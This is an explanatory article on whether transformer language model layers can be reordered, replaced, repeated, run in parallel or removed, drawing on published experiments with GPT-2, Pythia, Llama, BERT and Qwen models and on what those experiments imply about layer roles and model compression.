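# Whether transformer layers can be reordered or repeated without loss, and what this shows about layer roles

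## Transformer layers and the ways to rearrange them

Nearly all large language models are transformers, a type of neural network. The model takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), passes it through a stack of layers, and computes, at each position, a probability for every token that could come next. The layers all have the same design and differ only in their weights, the numbers learned in training. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer for machine translation, with two stacks of six layers. Llama2-7B, an open language model from Meta used in several of the main experiments on this subject, has 32 layers with about 202 million weights each.

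Because the layers share a design, anyone with a copy of a trained model can reorder its layers, skip some or run some twice without retraining. Several of these changes do much less harm than one would guess. This complicates a popular way of explaining language models, which breaks a model down into circuits. A circuit is a set of model components that together carry out an identifiable computation, and a description of one usually gives each component a job and a place in the sequence. Such descriptions would be harder to defend if layers could be reordered freely. But there are several quite different ways to rearrange layers, and a model may still work after one kind of change and fail after another.

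### What a layer computes

The model first converts each token into a vector, a list of numbers whose length is the same at every layer (512 in the original transformer, thousands in many later models). Each layer takes in one vector per position and adds another vector to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call the vector being updated the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. At any depth, it equals the token's starting vector plus everything the earlier layers have added. What one layer adds stays in the residual stream unless a later layer subtracts it.

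A layer has two parts, attention and an MLP (multilayer perceptron, a small conventional network). Attention moves information between tokens. It consists of several attention heads that run side by side with separate weights. Each head computes how much to take from each of the other tokens, mixes their information in those proportions, and adds the result to the current token's vector. In a model that predicts the next token, a head can draw only on the current token and earlier ones. The MLP then works on each token's vector separately. In the original transformer, it expands the vector from 512 numbers to 2,048, sets the negative ones to zero, and projects the result back down to 512. In the phrase "the river bank", for instance, attention can carry information about "river" to the position of "bank", and the MLP there can then work on the two together.

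Write $A_l$ for the attention part of layer $l$ and $M_l$ for its MLP. The whole layer is then

$$x_{l+1} = x_l + g_l(x_l), \qquad g_l(x) = A_l(x) + M_l\big(x + A_l(x)\big)$$

where $x_l$ is the residual stream on entry and $g_l(x_l)$ is the layer's update. The incoming vector passes through intact, which is why a model can lose a layer and still have something sensible to hand on. The update, however, depends on the incoming vector. A layer in a new position has the same weights as before and may still compute something different, because its input has changed.

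Some models differ from this in detail. The Pythia models run attention and the MLP in parallel within a layer, so the MLP does not use that layer's attention output (Lad, Lee and colleagues, 2024, *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*). Transformers also rescale their vectors at regular points to keep the numbers in a stable range. Vaswani and colleagues placed this rescaling, called normalisation, after each addition, so the original transformer follows the equation only up to a rescaling. The Llama models instead normalise the input to attention and to the MLP, which makes the rescaling part of $g_l$, so the equation holds exactly.

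Every layer accepts and returns vectors of the same length, so a model will still run if its layers are reordered, omitted or repeated, though its output may be poor. Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016) showed this in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks* using VGG, an older kind of image-recognition network in which each layer's output replaces its input. They gave all 15 layers the same width so that they could remove any one of them. Whichever layer they removed, the network still ran, but its accuracy fell to chance level.

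### Five interventions

All the interventions below apply to a frozen model, whose weights stay fixed after training. A six-layer model is enough to define each intervention.

| Intervention | Order of layers | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| None (original) | 1-2-3-4-5-6 | |
| Skipping | 1-2-4-5-6 | Can the model do without layer 3? |
| Interchange | 1-2-4-3-5-6 | Does it matter whether 3 or 4 runs first? |
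| Replacement | 1-2-4-4-5-6 | Can layer 4 do layer 3's work? |
| Block repetition | 1-2-3-4-3-4-5-6 | Does a second pass through 3 and 4 help or hurt? |
| Parallel execution | 1-2-(3 and 4 together)-5-6 | Does layer 4 need what layer 3 adds? |

Skipping layer 3 is equivalent to setting its update to zero, so Lad and colleagues call it zero ablation. Researchers who compress models call it pruning. Replacement can overwrite layer 3 with a copy of layer 4 or the reverse, and the two may do different amounts of damage. It can also cover many layers at once, as in *Transformer Layers as Painters*, where Sun, Pickett and colleagues (2024) overwrote a run of middle layers with copies of the centre layer. The total number of layers stays the same and the other middle layers never run, so this is replacement, although they describe it as looping on the centre layer. Block repetition instead keeps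 every original layer and adds extra passes.

Parallel execution hides a choice about how to merge the outputs. Calvo González, Paliotta and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging the true depth of LLMs*, start from a version that adds both updates in full:

$$x + g_3(x) + g_4(x)$$

Sun and colleagues average the layers' outputs instead, which for two layers gives $x + \tfrac{1}{2}\big(g_3(x) + g_4(x)\big)$. This halves each update, and with ten layers in parallel it would cut each to a tenth. If a model does badly with averaging, the smaller updates may be as much the cause as the loss of order, so results from the two papers are not directly comparable.

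The word "swap" is also ambiguous. Lad and colleagues use it for interchange. *No Free Swap* (Garcia, 2026), a preprint by a single independent researcher, uses replacement as its basic "swap operation" and interchange as an alternative test. The claim that "middle layers can be swapped" could therefore refer to either finding.

### Measuring the damage

KL divergence, perplexity and top-1 agreement are the usual measures of how far an intervention changes a model's next-token predictions. KL divergence (after Kullback and Leibler) compares the altered model's probabilities $q$ with the original's $p$ over all possible next tokens $w$:

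$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_w p(w)\,\ln\frac{p(w)}{q(w)}$$

It is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they move apart. Top-1 agreement is a cruder measure, the share of positions at which both models rank the same token first. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the actual text. It is calculated by taking the probability the model gave to each token that came next, averaging the negative logarithms, and raising $e$ to that average. A model that always spread its probability evenly over ten tokens, including the correct one, would have a perplexity of 10.

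Suppose only three words can follow "the cat sat on the". The original model gives "mat" a probability of 0.7, "sofa" 0.2 and "roof" 0.1, and the altered model gives them 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The KL divergence is 0.7 ln(0.7/0.5) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.3) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.2), or about 0.085, and both models rank "mat" first. After "she opened the", the original gives "door" 0.40, "window" 0.35 and "box" 0.25, and the altered model gives them 0.35, 0.40 and 0.25. The divergence here is only about 0.007, but the top word changes from "door" to "window", so top-1 agreement over the two positions is 50 percent. If the real text continued with "mat" and "window", the original model's perplexity is 1/√(0.7 × 0.35), about 2.02, and the altered model's is 1/√(0.5 × 0.40), about 2.24, even though the altered model gave "window" a higher probability than the original did.

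KL divergence and top-1 agreement measure how closely a modified model matches the original, including its mistakes, while perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. Perplexity also depends heavily on the model and the text. Calvo González and colleagues start from 6.2 for Llama 2 7B, and Garcia starts from 19.19 for GPT-2-Medium, a small older model, on different text, so only the change from each starting point shows the effect of the intervention.

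Some papers also report scores on question-answering and reasoning tests. Sun and colleagues rescale these scores for Llama2 so that 0 means random guessing and 1 means the intact model's score. They also test BERT, an older model that fills in missing words, but the standard evaluation for BERT includes some further training, during which the rearranged model can adapt.

### Four meanings of "interchangeable"

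People who call layers interchangeable may have any of four claims in mind:

- The layers can read each other's output, meaning that a layer still does something sensible with a residual stream from an unfamiliar depth.
- Their order matters little.
- One can substitute for another.
- One can be dispensed with.

The claim about reading claims the least, and the others depend on it, since every intervention in the table feeds at least one layer an input it did not get in training. Even if it holds, two layers may use a common format and do entirely different work, which is what Sun and colleagues conclude about middle layers. A harmless intervention also doesn't quite prove that a layer could read its new input, because a layer that could not read it might add almost nothing.

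Whether layers can be reordered, whether one can replace another, and whether one can be removed are independent questions, as an arithmetic example shows. In this example, the residual stream is a single number that equals 0 when it reaches layer 3, and the result is its value after the last of the layers in question has run.

| Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Original (3-4) | Interchange (4-3) | Replacement (4-4) | Skipping 3 (4 only) |
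|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| adds 2 | adds 5 | 7 | 7 | 10 | 5 |
| adds 1 | adds 1 to zero, 5 to anything else | 6 | 2 | 6 | 1 |
| adds 0 to zero, 8 to anything else | adds 5 | 5 | 13 | 10 | 5 |

The layers in the top row can run in any order without loss, but replacing one with a copy of another does not work, and neither does removing one. In the middle row, a copy of layer 4 can replace layer 3 without loss, but the two layers cannot be swapped and layer 3 cannot be removed. In the bottom row, layer 3 has no effect in its original position, so it can be removed without loss, but it does a lot of damage if it runs one step later.

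The middle row looks more contrived than the others, and Garcia's measurements support that impression. In every combination of model and layer pair that Garcia tested, interchange changed the output no more than replacement did. Garcia scores replacement by the worse of its two directions, which somewhat favors this result. Still, pairs that tolerate replacement in both directions have tended to tolerate interchange as well.

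The other separations appear in real models. When Sun and colleagues altered the middle layers of Llama2-7B, putting them in random order hurt performance less than removing them, and replacing them with copies of the centre layer hurt it most. Garcia used two of the tests to choose a layer to remove from Qwen3-8B, a 36-layer model from Alibaba. Removing layer 17, chosen with the interchange test, raised perplexity by 2.5 percent, while removing layer 32, chosen with the replacement test, raised it by 11.2 percent.

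In GPT-2-Medium, the replacement and skipping tests largely agree, but a layer that another can replace is still not dispensable. Layers 4 and 5 are the closest pair under replacement, with an average KL divergence of 0.036, and Garcia counts anything under 0.05 as functionally interchangeable. Yet skipping layer 5 raised perplexity from 19.19 to 20.17, about 5 percent. Skipping layer 15, which belongs to none of the ten closest pairs, raised it by almost exactly the same amount. Garcia takes this as a sign that replacement scores predict how much removing a layer raises perplexity. It seems at least as natural to conclude that the ranking made little difference here.

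### The residual-network experiments of 2016

Researchers were rearranging network layers before the transformer existed. Veit and colleagues studied residual networks, image-recognition networks made of blocks that, like transformer layers, add an update to their input. They built an equal-width VGG network for comparison. Their main residual network had 54 blocks and sorted small photographs into ten classes. Deleting a single block made no noticeable difference, except at the few points where the network reduces the image's resolution, where the effect was modest. With ten blocks deleted, the error rate was still only around 20 percent. When they swapped randomly chosen pairs of blocks, the error rose smoothly with the amount of disorder.

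Their explanation starts from writing the network out in full. For two blocks with updates $f_1$ and $f_2$ and input $y_0$, the output is

$$y_2 = y_0 + f_1(y_0) + f_2\big(y_0 + f_1(y_0)\big)$$

A signal can go through each block or around it, which gives four routes here and $2^n$ routes for $n$ blocks. In the 54-block network, more than 95 percent of the routes pass through between 19 and 35 blocks. Deleting a block closes half the routes and leaves the rest open, whereas deleting a layer from VGG closes its only route. Veit and colleagues therefore read a residual network as something close to an ensemble of many shallower networks, whose combined output gets worse gradually as some of them are removed. This description is only partly accurate, because $f_2$ is not linear. Its response to $y_0 + f_1(y_0)$ does not split into one response to each term, so the routes are not really separate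 networks.

Greff, Srivastava and Schmidhuber (2016), in *Highway and Residual Networks learn Unrolled Iterative Estimation*, thought that the ensemble reading didn't explain how a block can keep working when its input has changed. They proposed that neighbouring blocks all work on the same features. The first block makes a rough estimate of them and the later ones refine it, so a missing or misplaced block leaves the estimate rougher but still in a form that the next block can use. If so, the differences between the intermediate and final values should average zero, and their spread should shrink from block to block. They checked this on a 50-layer residual network with 5,000 images. The average difference stayed close to zero in three of the network's four stages (runs of blocks of the same width), but the last stage underestimated the final values. The spread narrowed within each stage.

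They also pointed out that Veit and colleagues had only shuffled blocks within a stage, because exchanged blocks must have matching widths. A transformer's residual stream has the same width throughout, so any layer can be moved to any position. Researchers have since applied the idea of gradual refinement to language models under the name of iterative inference, in which overlapping layers each improve a shared estimate. Lad and colleagues contrast this with the circuit view, in which specialised components have distinct roles.

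## Running layers in a different order

Swapping two neighbouring layers should have little effect if both only refine a shared estimate, but a large effect if one uses what the other has written. A small effect doesn't prove that the layers only refine a shared estimate, because a model can perform well after a swap for other reasons.

### What an interchange changes

Let layers $i$ and $j$ be neighbours, and let $x$ be the residual stream on entry, at all token positions together. In the original order, layer $j$ receives a stream that already includes layer $i$'s update, and the result is

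$$x + g_i(x) + g_j\big(x + g_i(x)\big)$$

With the two layers interchanged, it is

$$x + g_j(x) + g_i\big(x + g_j(x)\big)$$

Subtracting the second expression from the first gives the difference

$$D = \Big[g_j\big(x + g_i(x)\big) - g_j(x)\Big] - \Big[g_i\big(x + g_j(x)\big) - g_i(x)\Big]$$

The first bracket is the part of layer $j$'s update that exists only because layer $i$ has already run. The second is the change in layer $i$'s update when layer $j$ runs before it, an order that never occurs in the original model.

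$D$ is zero when both brackets are zero, meaning that neither layer's update depends on the other's. It is also zero when the brackets are equal, as they always are for identical layers. Suppose that each of two layers doubles its input by adding a copy of it. An input of 1 becomes 4 in either order, even though the second layer adds 2 instead of 1 only because the first has run. So a harmless swap does not prove that two layers work independently.

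Running the layers in parallel tests independence more directly. When the model adds both updates in full, the output is $x + g_i(x) + g_j(x)$, which differs from the original only by the first bracket. The two doubling layers now give 3 instead of 4, which reveals the dependence that the interchange hid.

When the updates are small, a simpler formula is nearly right. Write $J_j$ for the Jacobian of layer $j$'s update, the matrix of rates at which the update responds to small changes in its input. Then

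$$D \approx J_j\,g_i(x) - J_i\,g_j(x)$$

The first term is small if layer $j$ is insensitive to the directions in which layer $i$ writes, or if layer $i$ writes little. Interchanging some pairs may therefore do little damage only because their updates are small. Garcia uses Jacobians in a similar way to explain why interchange can do less damage than replacement in Pythia-410M. The deep layers in that model can amplify the error from a replaced layer, while the terms from interchange stay comparatively small.

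The same approximation covers longer rearrangements, because any new order can be reached by repeatedly swapping neighbouring layers. Reversing ten layers inverts all 45 pairs among them, and a random order inverts half of the pairs on average. Running the ten in parallel removes the earlier layer's influence on the later one in all 45 pairs, without inverting any.

### A lost step

An example with two simple layers shows how reordering can go wrong. Suppose the residual stream holds three numbers $(a, b, c)$, starting at $(1, 0, 0)$. Layer P adds $a$ to $b$, and layer Q adds $b$ to $c$. Running P and then Q copies the 1 from $a$ to $b$ and then to $c$. This is a small case of composition, where a later component uses what an earlier one wrote.

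| Order | Successive states |
|---|---|
| P, Q (original) | (1,0,0) → (1,1,0) → (1,1,1) |
| Q, P | (1,0,0) → (1,0,0) → (1,1,0) |
| P and Q in parallel | (1,0,0) → (1,1,0) |
| Q, P, Q, P | (1,0,0) → (1,0,0) → (1,1,0) → (1,1,1) → (1,2,1) |

When Q runs first, $b$ is still zero, so Q has nothing to copy and $c$ stays at zero. The same happens to $c$ when the layers run in parallel. A second pass in the wrong order corrects $c$, because Q can now copy the 1 that P wrote to $b$. But P also runs again and raises $b$ to 2, so the state is correct after three steps and wrong after the fourth. The overshoot would affect a later layer that uses the exact value of $b$, but not one that only responds to whether $b$ is positive.

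In a real model, a dependence like this one might matter for only a small share of tokens. Lad and colleagues average over many tokens, which they acknowledge can hide effects on particular kinds of token, so a low average could still include a few large failures.

### Exchanging neighbours

Lad and colleagues swapped each pair of neighbouring layers in four GPT-2 and four Pythia models with 12 to 48 layers. They measured the effect using one million tokens from the Pile, a large open collection of text. The June 2025 revision of their paper covers 16 models from five families, including Microsoft's Phi, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.2, but its main results on swapping and deleting layers still come from GPT-2 and Pythia, which date from 2019 and 2023.

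Lad and colleagues paired each swap of adjacent layers with a deletion. If the swap ran the layers in the order 1-2-4-3-5, the deletion ran 1-2-4-5, so the two differed only in whether layer 3 ran one step late or not at all. Among the middle layers, swapping did less harm than deleting, so a layer that runs late evidently still contributes something useful. Lad and colleagues take this as a sign that some of the model's operations commute, meaning their order makes no difference, but they want more experiments before concluding that.

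The models kept 72 to 95 percent of their original top predictions. That range must exclude the first layer, because moving or deleting it ruined the predictions in every model. The predictions spread over a great many words, as if the model had hardly any information about what came next. Swapping the last two layers had a similar effect in some models, but the GPT-2 models mostly kept their predictions.

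Even with 95 percent agreement on individual tokens, the altered model can diverge from the original over a long answer. If disagreements occurred independently from token to token, it would write the same 20 tokens as the original only about 36 percent of the time. At 72 percent agreement it would almost never do so. Many of the different continuations would be just as good, but in a calculation one wrong token can make the answer wrong.

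Experiments on other models gave similar results. Sun and colleagues found that Llama2-7B still performed well on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, after they swapped neighbouring layers, except among the first few and the last few. Zhao, Pascual and colleagues (2021), in *Of Non-Linearity and Commutativity in BERT*, had earlier tried this on BERT-base, which has 12 layers, after training it to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The intact model got 80.14 percent of 983 test examples right, and swapping two neighbouring layers lowered accuracy by about 2 percent on average.

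Zhao and colleagues also tried swapping each of the 66 possible pairs of layers. Accuracy generally fell more when the two layers were farther apart, but the trend reversed for layers at opposite ends of the model. Accuracy was 62 percent with layers 1 and 11 swapped and 70 percent with layers 1 and 12 swapped. They infer that the first and last layers are remarkably similar. That seems a lot to conclude when only three pairs are this far apart, particularly since these two swaps still lowered accuracy by 18 and 10 points. Swapping distant layers also changes the input of every layer in between, so the drop in accuracy doesn't depend only on how similar the two swapped layers are.

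### Overlapping work or separate work

The algebra leaves two main explanations for why swapping two layers with sizeable updates can be harmless. The layers may do overlapping work, so that either can go first, or neither may use what the other adds. Lad and colleagues have some evidence on where each explanation applies. In Pythia 1.4B and GPT-2 XL, they recorded what each layer's attention and MLP added before and after a swap. They compared the directions of these additions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors pointing the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. When a layer moved one place earlier, they compared its new output with its old output and with the old output of the layer whose place it took.

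Between the model's earliest layers and its midpoint, a moved MLP's output was more like that of the MLP it displaced than like its own output in its original position. From about the midpoint on, each MLP added much the same thing wherever it ran, and this was nearly perpendicular to what its neighbours added. The first pattern is close to what identical layers would produce and the second to what independent layers would, but neither match is exact because cosine similarity ignores the size of an update. Attention was less consistent. In the second half of Pythia, its output came to depend more on position, whereas in GPT-2 the attention parts of neighbouring layers became increasingly alike.

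So swapping layers probably does little harm for different reasons at different depths. Layers whose functions overlap might be able to do some of each other's work, whereas a late MLP that keeps making the same distinctive contribution looks specialised, even if it can run one step early.

Skip connections, which add the input of each part of a layer to its output, also help a network tolerate reordering. Zhao and colleagues tested their effect in a small image-recognition network that classified handwritten digits with 99.1 percent accuracy, because BERT would not train properly without skip connections. In the plain version, swapping neighbouring layers reduced accuracy to chance, and adding layer normalisation did not help. With skip connections added, the swap did almost no harm.

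Skip connections give a transformer some tolerance to reordering, even before training has given the layers any roles. Without them, running two layers in either order computes $g_j(g_i(x))$ or $g_i(g_j(x))$, which may have nothing in common. With skip connections, both orders contain $x + g_i(x) + g_j(x)$ and differ only in how the first layer's update changes the second's.

### Shuffling and reversing many layers

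Zhao and colleagues then shuffled larger parts of BERT. They chose $k$ of the twelve layers at random to keep in place, permuted the others at random, and made 100 models for each value of $k$. Accuracy fell steadily as $k$ decreased, but the median model dropped to chance level, 33 percent on this task, only when $k$ was three or less.

They then trained the shuffled models on the task for three more epochs (passes through the training examples). This took fewer than 2,000 weight updates, compared with more than a million in BERT's original training. Some models with five or more fixed layers now matched or beat the intact model, and even the more thoroughly shuffled models recovered much of their accuracy. With 100 models for each $k$ and only 983 test examples, luck probably contributed to the best scores, but it is less likely to explain the general recovery.

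Zhao and colleagues take the recovery as a sign that most layers are very similar, but it could equally mean that a layer's weights can adapt quickly to a new position, whatever the layer did before. Their own results count against the layers being too similar, because models made of one BERT layer repeated 12 times did no better than guessing. Three epochs of training improved these models considerably, especially those that repeated one of layers 2 to 5.

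Zhao and colleagues also suggest that the model extracts low-level features such as grammar first, whichever layers run first, and that early layers have no special ability to do this. The behaviour of moved MLPs in the first half of GPT-2 and Pythia gives this some support. But performance falls to chance when most layers change places, which would be unlikely if layers could take on whatever work came next.

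*Transformer Layers as Painters* extends the test to larger language models and compares several rearrangements under the same conditions. The title likens layers to a line of painters passing along a canvas, each of whom may add a few strokes or leave it untouched. Sun and colleagues keep the first and last few layers unchanged and alter $M$ layers around the centre, with $M ranging from one to nearly the whole stack. Their main models are Llama2-7B, from 2023, and BERT-Large, which has 24 layers. They test Llama2-7B on LAMBADA, science questions (ARC), everyday situations (HellaSwag), ambiguous pronouns (WinoGrande) and school mathematics problems (GSM8K), and take the median of the rescaled scores.

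The variants rank as follows, from least to most harmful.

| Variant | What runs in place of 3-4-5 |
|---|---|
| Looped parallel | 3, 4 and 5 together, three times over |
| Random order | 4-3-5, for example |
| Reversed order | 5-4-3 |
| Parallel | 3, 4 and 5 together, once |
| Skipping | nothing |
| Copies of the centre layer | 4-4-4 |

Each random-order score is an average over ten random orders. Both reordered versions got worse gradually as $M$ grew, and both did better than skipping the same layers. Lad and colleagues found the same pattern with neighbouring layers, where a layer in the wrong place usually helps more than an absent one. Random order did better than reversed order, which Sun and colleagues explain by noting that a reversal inverts every pair of layers, whereas any other order leaves some pairs in their original order. They conclude that layer order matters "somewhat".

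Skipping layers also led to a gradual decline in performance, and the trend was much the same in the 7B, 13B and 70B versions of Llama2 when the skipped layers were counted as a share of the total. Training the shortened 7B models for one epoch on ARC helped when fewer than 30 percent of the layers were missing and hurt when more were missing.

Tolerance of reordering varied among the other models in the study. Mistral-7B, whose design is close to Llama2's, behaved much like Llama2. Pythia-6.9B was less robust, especially to changes of order. To keep BERT from adapting during evaluation, Sun and colleagues repeated its tests with the model frozen, training only an added output layer. Even with the model frozen, the looped parallel version sometimes outperformed the intact one.

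Calvo González and colleagues (2025) found that shuffling layers 15 to 25 of a 32-layer Llama model raised perplexity by 2.9, while shuffling the early layers or the last two raised it much more. An increase of 2.9 is nearly half of Llama 2 7B's starting perplexity of 6.2, but they call it surprisingly low, and it is low for shuffling a third of the model.

*When Does Depth Help?* (2026) reports on reordering outside language, in tabular foundation models, which make predictions from tables of data. Across 60 datasets, average accuracy was 0.806 with the layers in their learned order, 0.650 with them shuffled and 0.682 with the order completely reversed. The learned order beat the shuffled one on 58 datasets and the reversed one on 56. These losses are large, but a complete reversal also moves the first and last layers, which Sun and colleagues left in place. Reversal did slightly less harm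 than shuffling, the opposite of the result for Llama2, so the number of inverted layer pairs cannot fully explain the harm. Reordering a frozen model also differs from training a model to be reordered. In *Library of Layers (LoL)*, Rahmani, McLeish and colleagues (2026) train a model that chooses its layer order while it runs.

### Running layers in parallel

If a layer's presence matters more than its position, it may be possible to run several layers at the same time, which would make a model faster. Sun and colleagues estimate that running the middle layers of Llama2-7B in parallel, with about eight layers left in sequence at each end, would roughly halve its response time, given enough memory.

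Calvo González and colleagues ran layers 17 to 27 in parallel, which reduced the number of sequential steps from 32 to 23 and raised perplexity by 3.1 points. In another version, they grouped layers 4 to 29 into consecutive pairs and ran the two layers in each pair in parallel. This reduced the number of steps to 19 and raised perplexity by 2.9 points. Pairing removes far fewer dependencies, since each layer misses the update of at most one other layer, yet perplexity rose by about as much. Perhaps layers depend most on their immediate neighbours, or the dependencies are stronger in the earlier layers that only the paired version changed.

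In the ranking by Sun and colleagues, parallel execution did better than skipping but worse than reversal, which they call curious. It is curious because a reversed stack gives almost every layer an unfamiliar input, while a parallel one at least gives every layer the stream that entered the middle of the model. Their averaging may account for it, since it shrinks each of the $M$ updates to $1/M$ of its size:

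$$x + \frac{1}{M}\sum_{l} g_l(x)$$

A reversed stack adds every update in full. In the example with P and Q, reversing the order gives (1, 1, 0), and so does running the layers in parallel with full updates. Averaging the parallel updates gives (1, ½, 0), which is further from the correct (1, 1, 1).

The looped version feeds this average back into the same layers. Sun and colleagues tried it because some layers may contribute only after others have, as a painter of wheels may wait until there is a car on the canvas. Three passes did much better than one, except at $M = 1$, where a single pass is the intact model and looping repeats one layer three times. When they tried between 1 and 28 passes, the best number was roughly proportional to $M$, except when nearly all the layers ran in parallel ($M = 29$ and $M = 31$).

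Averaging could also explain that proportionality, though Sun and colleagues do not discuss this. If each pass adds only $1/M$ of every update, and the updates change little between passes, then each layer needs about $M$ passes to contribute its usual amount. With P and Q, the first averaged pass gives (1, ½, 0) and the second gives (1, 1, ¼). After two passes, $b$ has reached its correct value and $c$ has received part of the lost step.

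However, the dependence explanation predicts much the same thing. In a chain of $M$ layers that each need the previous one's output, information can advance by only one layer per parallel pass, so longer chains need more passes. Repeating the experiment with the updates added in full could distinguish the two explanations. If small updates were the main problem, the best number of passes should then grow much less with $M$.

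Smaller updates can't explain everything. With 15 layers in parallel, three passes give each layer only about a fifth of its normal weight, yet looping three times did better overall than running the layers in a random order at full weight. Small updates may be safer when layers get inputs they never received in training, because each mistake then has less effect.

### Which tasks suffer most

The losses differed greatly between tasks, which the median scores don't show. For most of the variants, including reversal, skipping and parallel execution, Llama2-7B's scores fell more on the mathematics problems of GSM8K and the science questions of ARC than on HellaSwag and WinoGrande. Under parallel execution, performance declined gradually on every test except GSM8K.

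Sun and colleagues suggest that reasoning depends on the model carrying out steps in a definite order within a single pass, while choosing a plausible ending for an everyday situation does not. This fits the example above, where swapping P and Q would break a model that needed $c$ but not one that needed only $b$.

In one GSM8K problem, someone buys three sets of clothes, with shorts at $16.50, trousers at $22.50 and shoes at $42. The intact model multiplies each price by three and correctly gets $243. With a few middle layers run in parallel, the model sets up the same multiplications but miscalculates, making three times 16.50 equal 50.50 and three times 42 equal 142, and finishes with a total of $192.50. Sun and colleagues take this as a hint that arithmetic depends especially on layer order, though one example can't support a stronger conclusion.

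GSM8K also differs from the other tests because the model has to write out a solution, so an early mistake carries over into everything that follows. On HellaSwag and WinoGrande, the model only chooses between given answers. A small loss of accuracy per token could therefore produce a large drop on GSM8K even if arithmetic were no more sensitive to layer order than other tasks. ARC is better evidence for the view of Sun and colleagues, because it is also multiple choice and accuracy still fell steeply. But its questions test scientific knowledge as well as reasoning, so the drop does not show that the loss of a sequence of steps caused it.

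## Skipping layers

Skipping a layer is the most common way to test how much it matters. Lad et al. and Sun et al. found that models can usually lose a few middle layers and still work. Those layers may still do a lot when they are present, because skipping only measures how well the rest of the model works without them.

### What the measurement includes

Skipping layer $l$ changes the final residual stream by

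$$-\,g_l(x_l) + \sum_{k>l}\Big[g_k(x'_k) - g_k(x_k)\Big]$$

where $x'_k$ is the input that layer $k$ receives after the skip. The first term is the missing update. The sum is the change in all the later updates, which now start from different inputs. This change makes the damage worse if later layers needed what layer $l$ wrote, but it can also cancel part of the damage. The perplexity after a skip reflects both terms together, so it doesn't show how large either one is.

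### Removing layers to make models smaller

Much of the evidence on skipping comes from attempts to compress models. Men, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *ShortGPT*, ranked layers by a score they call Block Influence:

$$\mathrm{BI}_l = 1 - \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{x_l \cdot x_{l+1}}{\|x_l\|\,\|x_{l+1}\|}\right]$$

The fraction is the cosine similarity between the layer's input and its output, and $\mathbb{E}$ averages over tokens and texts. A layer that leaves the direction of the residual stream unchanged scores zero. Men and colleagues deleted the lowest-scoring layers without retraining the model.

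After losing about 27 percent of its weights in this way, Llama2-7B scored 44.0 on MMLU, down from 45.4. MMLU is a set of multiple-choice exam questions on which guessing scores 25. The shortened model kept 86 percent of its average score across 13 benchmarks. But its score on XSum, where the model has to write a summary, fell from 19.4 to 0.67. This collapse does not always happen, since Llama2-13B kept most of its XSum score after losing 10 of its 40 layers.

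Block Influence measures only the layer itself, so a layer that makes a small change of direction can score low and still matter a great deal if later layers are sensitive to that change. Garcia found that in Llama-3.1-8B, removing the three lowest-scoring layers (2, 3 and 5) raised perplexity by 490 percent, while removing three randomly chosen layers raised it by 40 percent.

Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, removed runs of consecutive layers. For each run of $n$ layers, they measured the angle between the residual stream entering it and the stream leaving it, at the last token of each text:

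$$d = \frac{1}{\pi}\arccos\left(\frac{x_l \cdot x_{l+n}}{\|x_l\|\,\|x_{l+n}\|}\right)$$

They removed the run of layers with the smallest average angle between its input and output, because the next layer would then receive nearly the same input as before. They then "healed" the model with a small amount of further training on web text.

The Llama-2 models kept nearly all their MMLU accuracy until 45 to 55 percent of the layers were removed, then dropped abruptly to the level of random guessing. The drop came at about 35 percent for Mistral-7B, 25 percent for Phi-2 and 20 percent for the Qwen models. After healing, next-token prediction error rose slowly and steadily as more layers were removed, with no jump where MMLU accuracy collapsed. The models were therefore losing something from the start that MMLU did not detect.

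Gromov and colleagues also tried removing the deepest layers except the last one. Without healing, accuracy soon fell close to guessing, but with healing this worked about as well as using angle to choose which run of layers to remove. They conclude that healing repairs the mismatch at the join and does not teach the model new knowledge. If so, a large drop in performance after a skip does not prove that the missing layers held anything essential, since the drop may come from the next layer receiving unfamiliar input.

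### Which abilities fail first

Llama-2-70B's scores on GSM8K and HellaSwag began to fall as soon as Gromov and colleagues removed any layers. They thought the deeper layers might matter either for reasoning or whenever the model has to write many tokens before it answers. To test this, they had the model write out its reasoning on MMLU questions. Accuracy again stayed flat over a wide range of removals, which they took as initial evidence that the deeper layers matter for reasoning. However, the intact model scored about 43 percent when it wrote out its reasoning and 69 percent when it didn't, so this was a weak test of whether the model could still write at length after losing layers.

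Newer models write thousands of tokens of reasoning and depend on them for hard problems. Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *When Fewer Layers Break More Chains*, removed one to three layers from two such models and let them reason for between 512 and 8,192 tokens. The intact models did better with more tokens. Qwen3-8B scored far lower and gained little from extra tokens after losing two or three of its 36 layers, although its MMLU score declined only gradually as more layers were removed. The other model, s1.1-7B, was badly impaired after losing one layer. It often repeated itself, and on one problem it correctly found the prime number 17 and then kept repeating a single statement about divisibility.

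The effect of removing one layer from Qwen3-8B is less clear. Wang and colleagues say the model's performance collapsed on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems, but elsewhere they say it largely kept its ability to benefit from longer reasoning. Further training on 10,000 worked solutions helped the models that had lost two or three layers, but they still fell further behind the intact model as the token limit rose.

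Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, removed single layers from Llama-3.1-8B and gave it 200 problems such as (7 + 5) − 6, checking only the first token of the answer. Accuracy fell substantially when the missing layer was near the middle. Errors can't build up over a one-token answer, so the drop suggests that arithmetic itself got worse, a possibility that the GSM8K results of Sun and colleagues left open.

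The critical layers differed between models and tasks. Removing layer 23 from Qwen-2.5-7B sharply increased mismatched brackets in its code, while removing some of its early layers made almost no difference. Removing layer 24 from Mistral-7B made it ramble after giving a valid answer but did not lower its task scores. Removing a single layer mostly did little harm to summaries, unlike the much heavier pruning of Llama2-7B.

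Shrestha and colleagues also removed a quarter of the layers and retrained the models on answers written by the intact versions. Llama-3.1-8B recovered about 90 percent of its original performance on multiple-choice tests but only 63 percent on tasks that required writing an answer. In a more favourable test, they retrained all the weights on GSM8K problems, and the shortened Llama improved from 0.9 to 51.5 percent, compared with 79.3 percent for the intact model. They do not claim that recovery is impossible, and much more training might close the gap.

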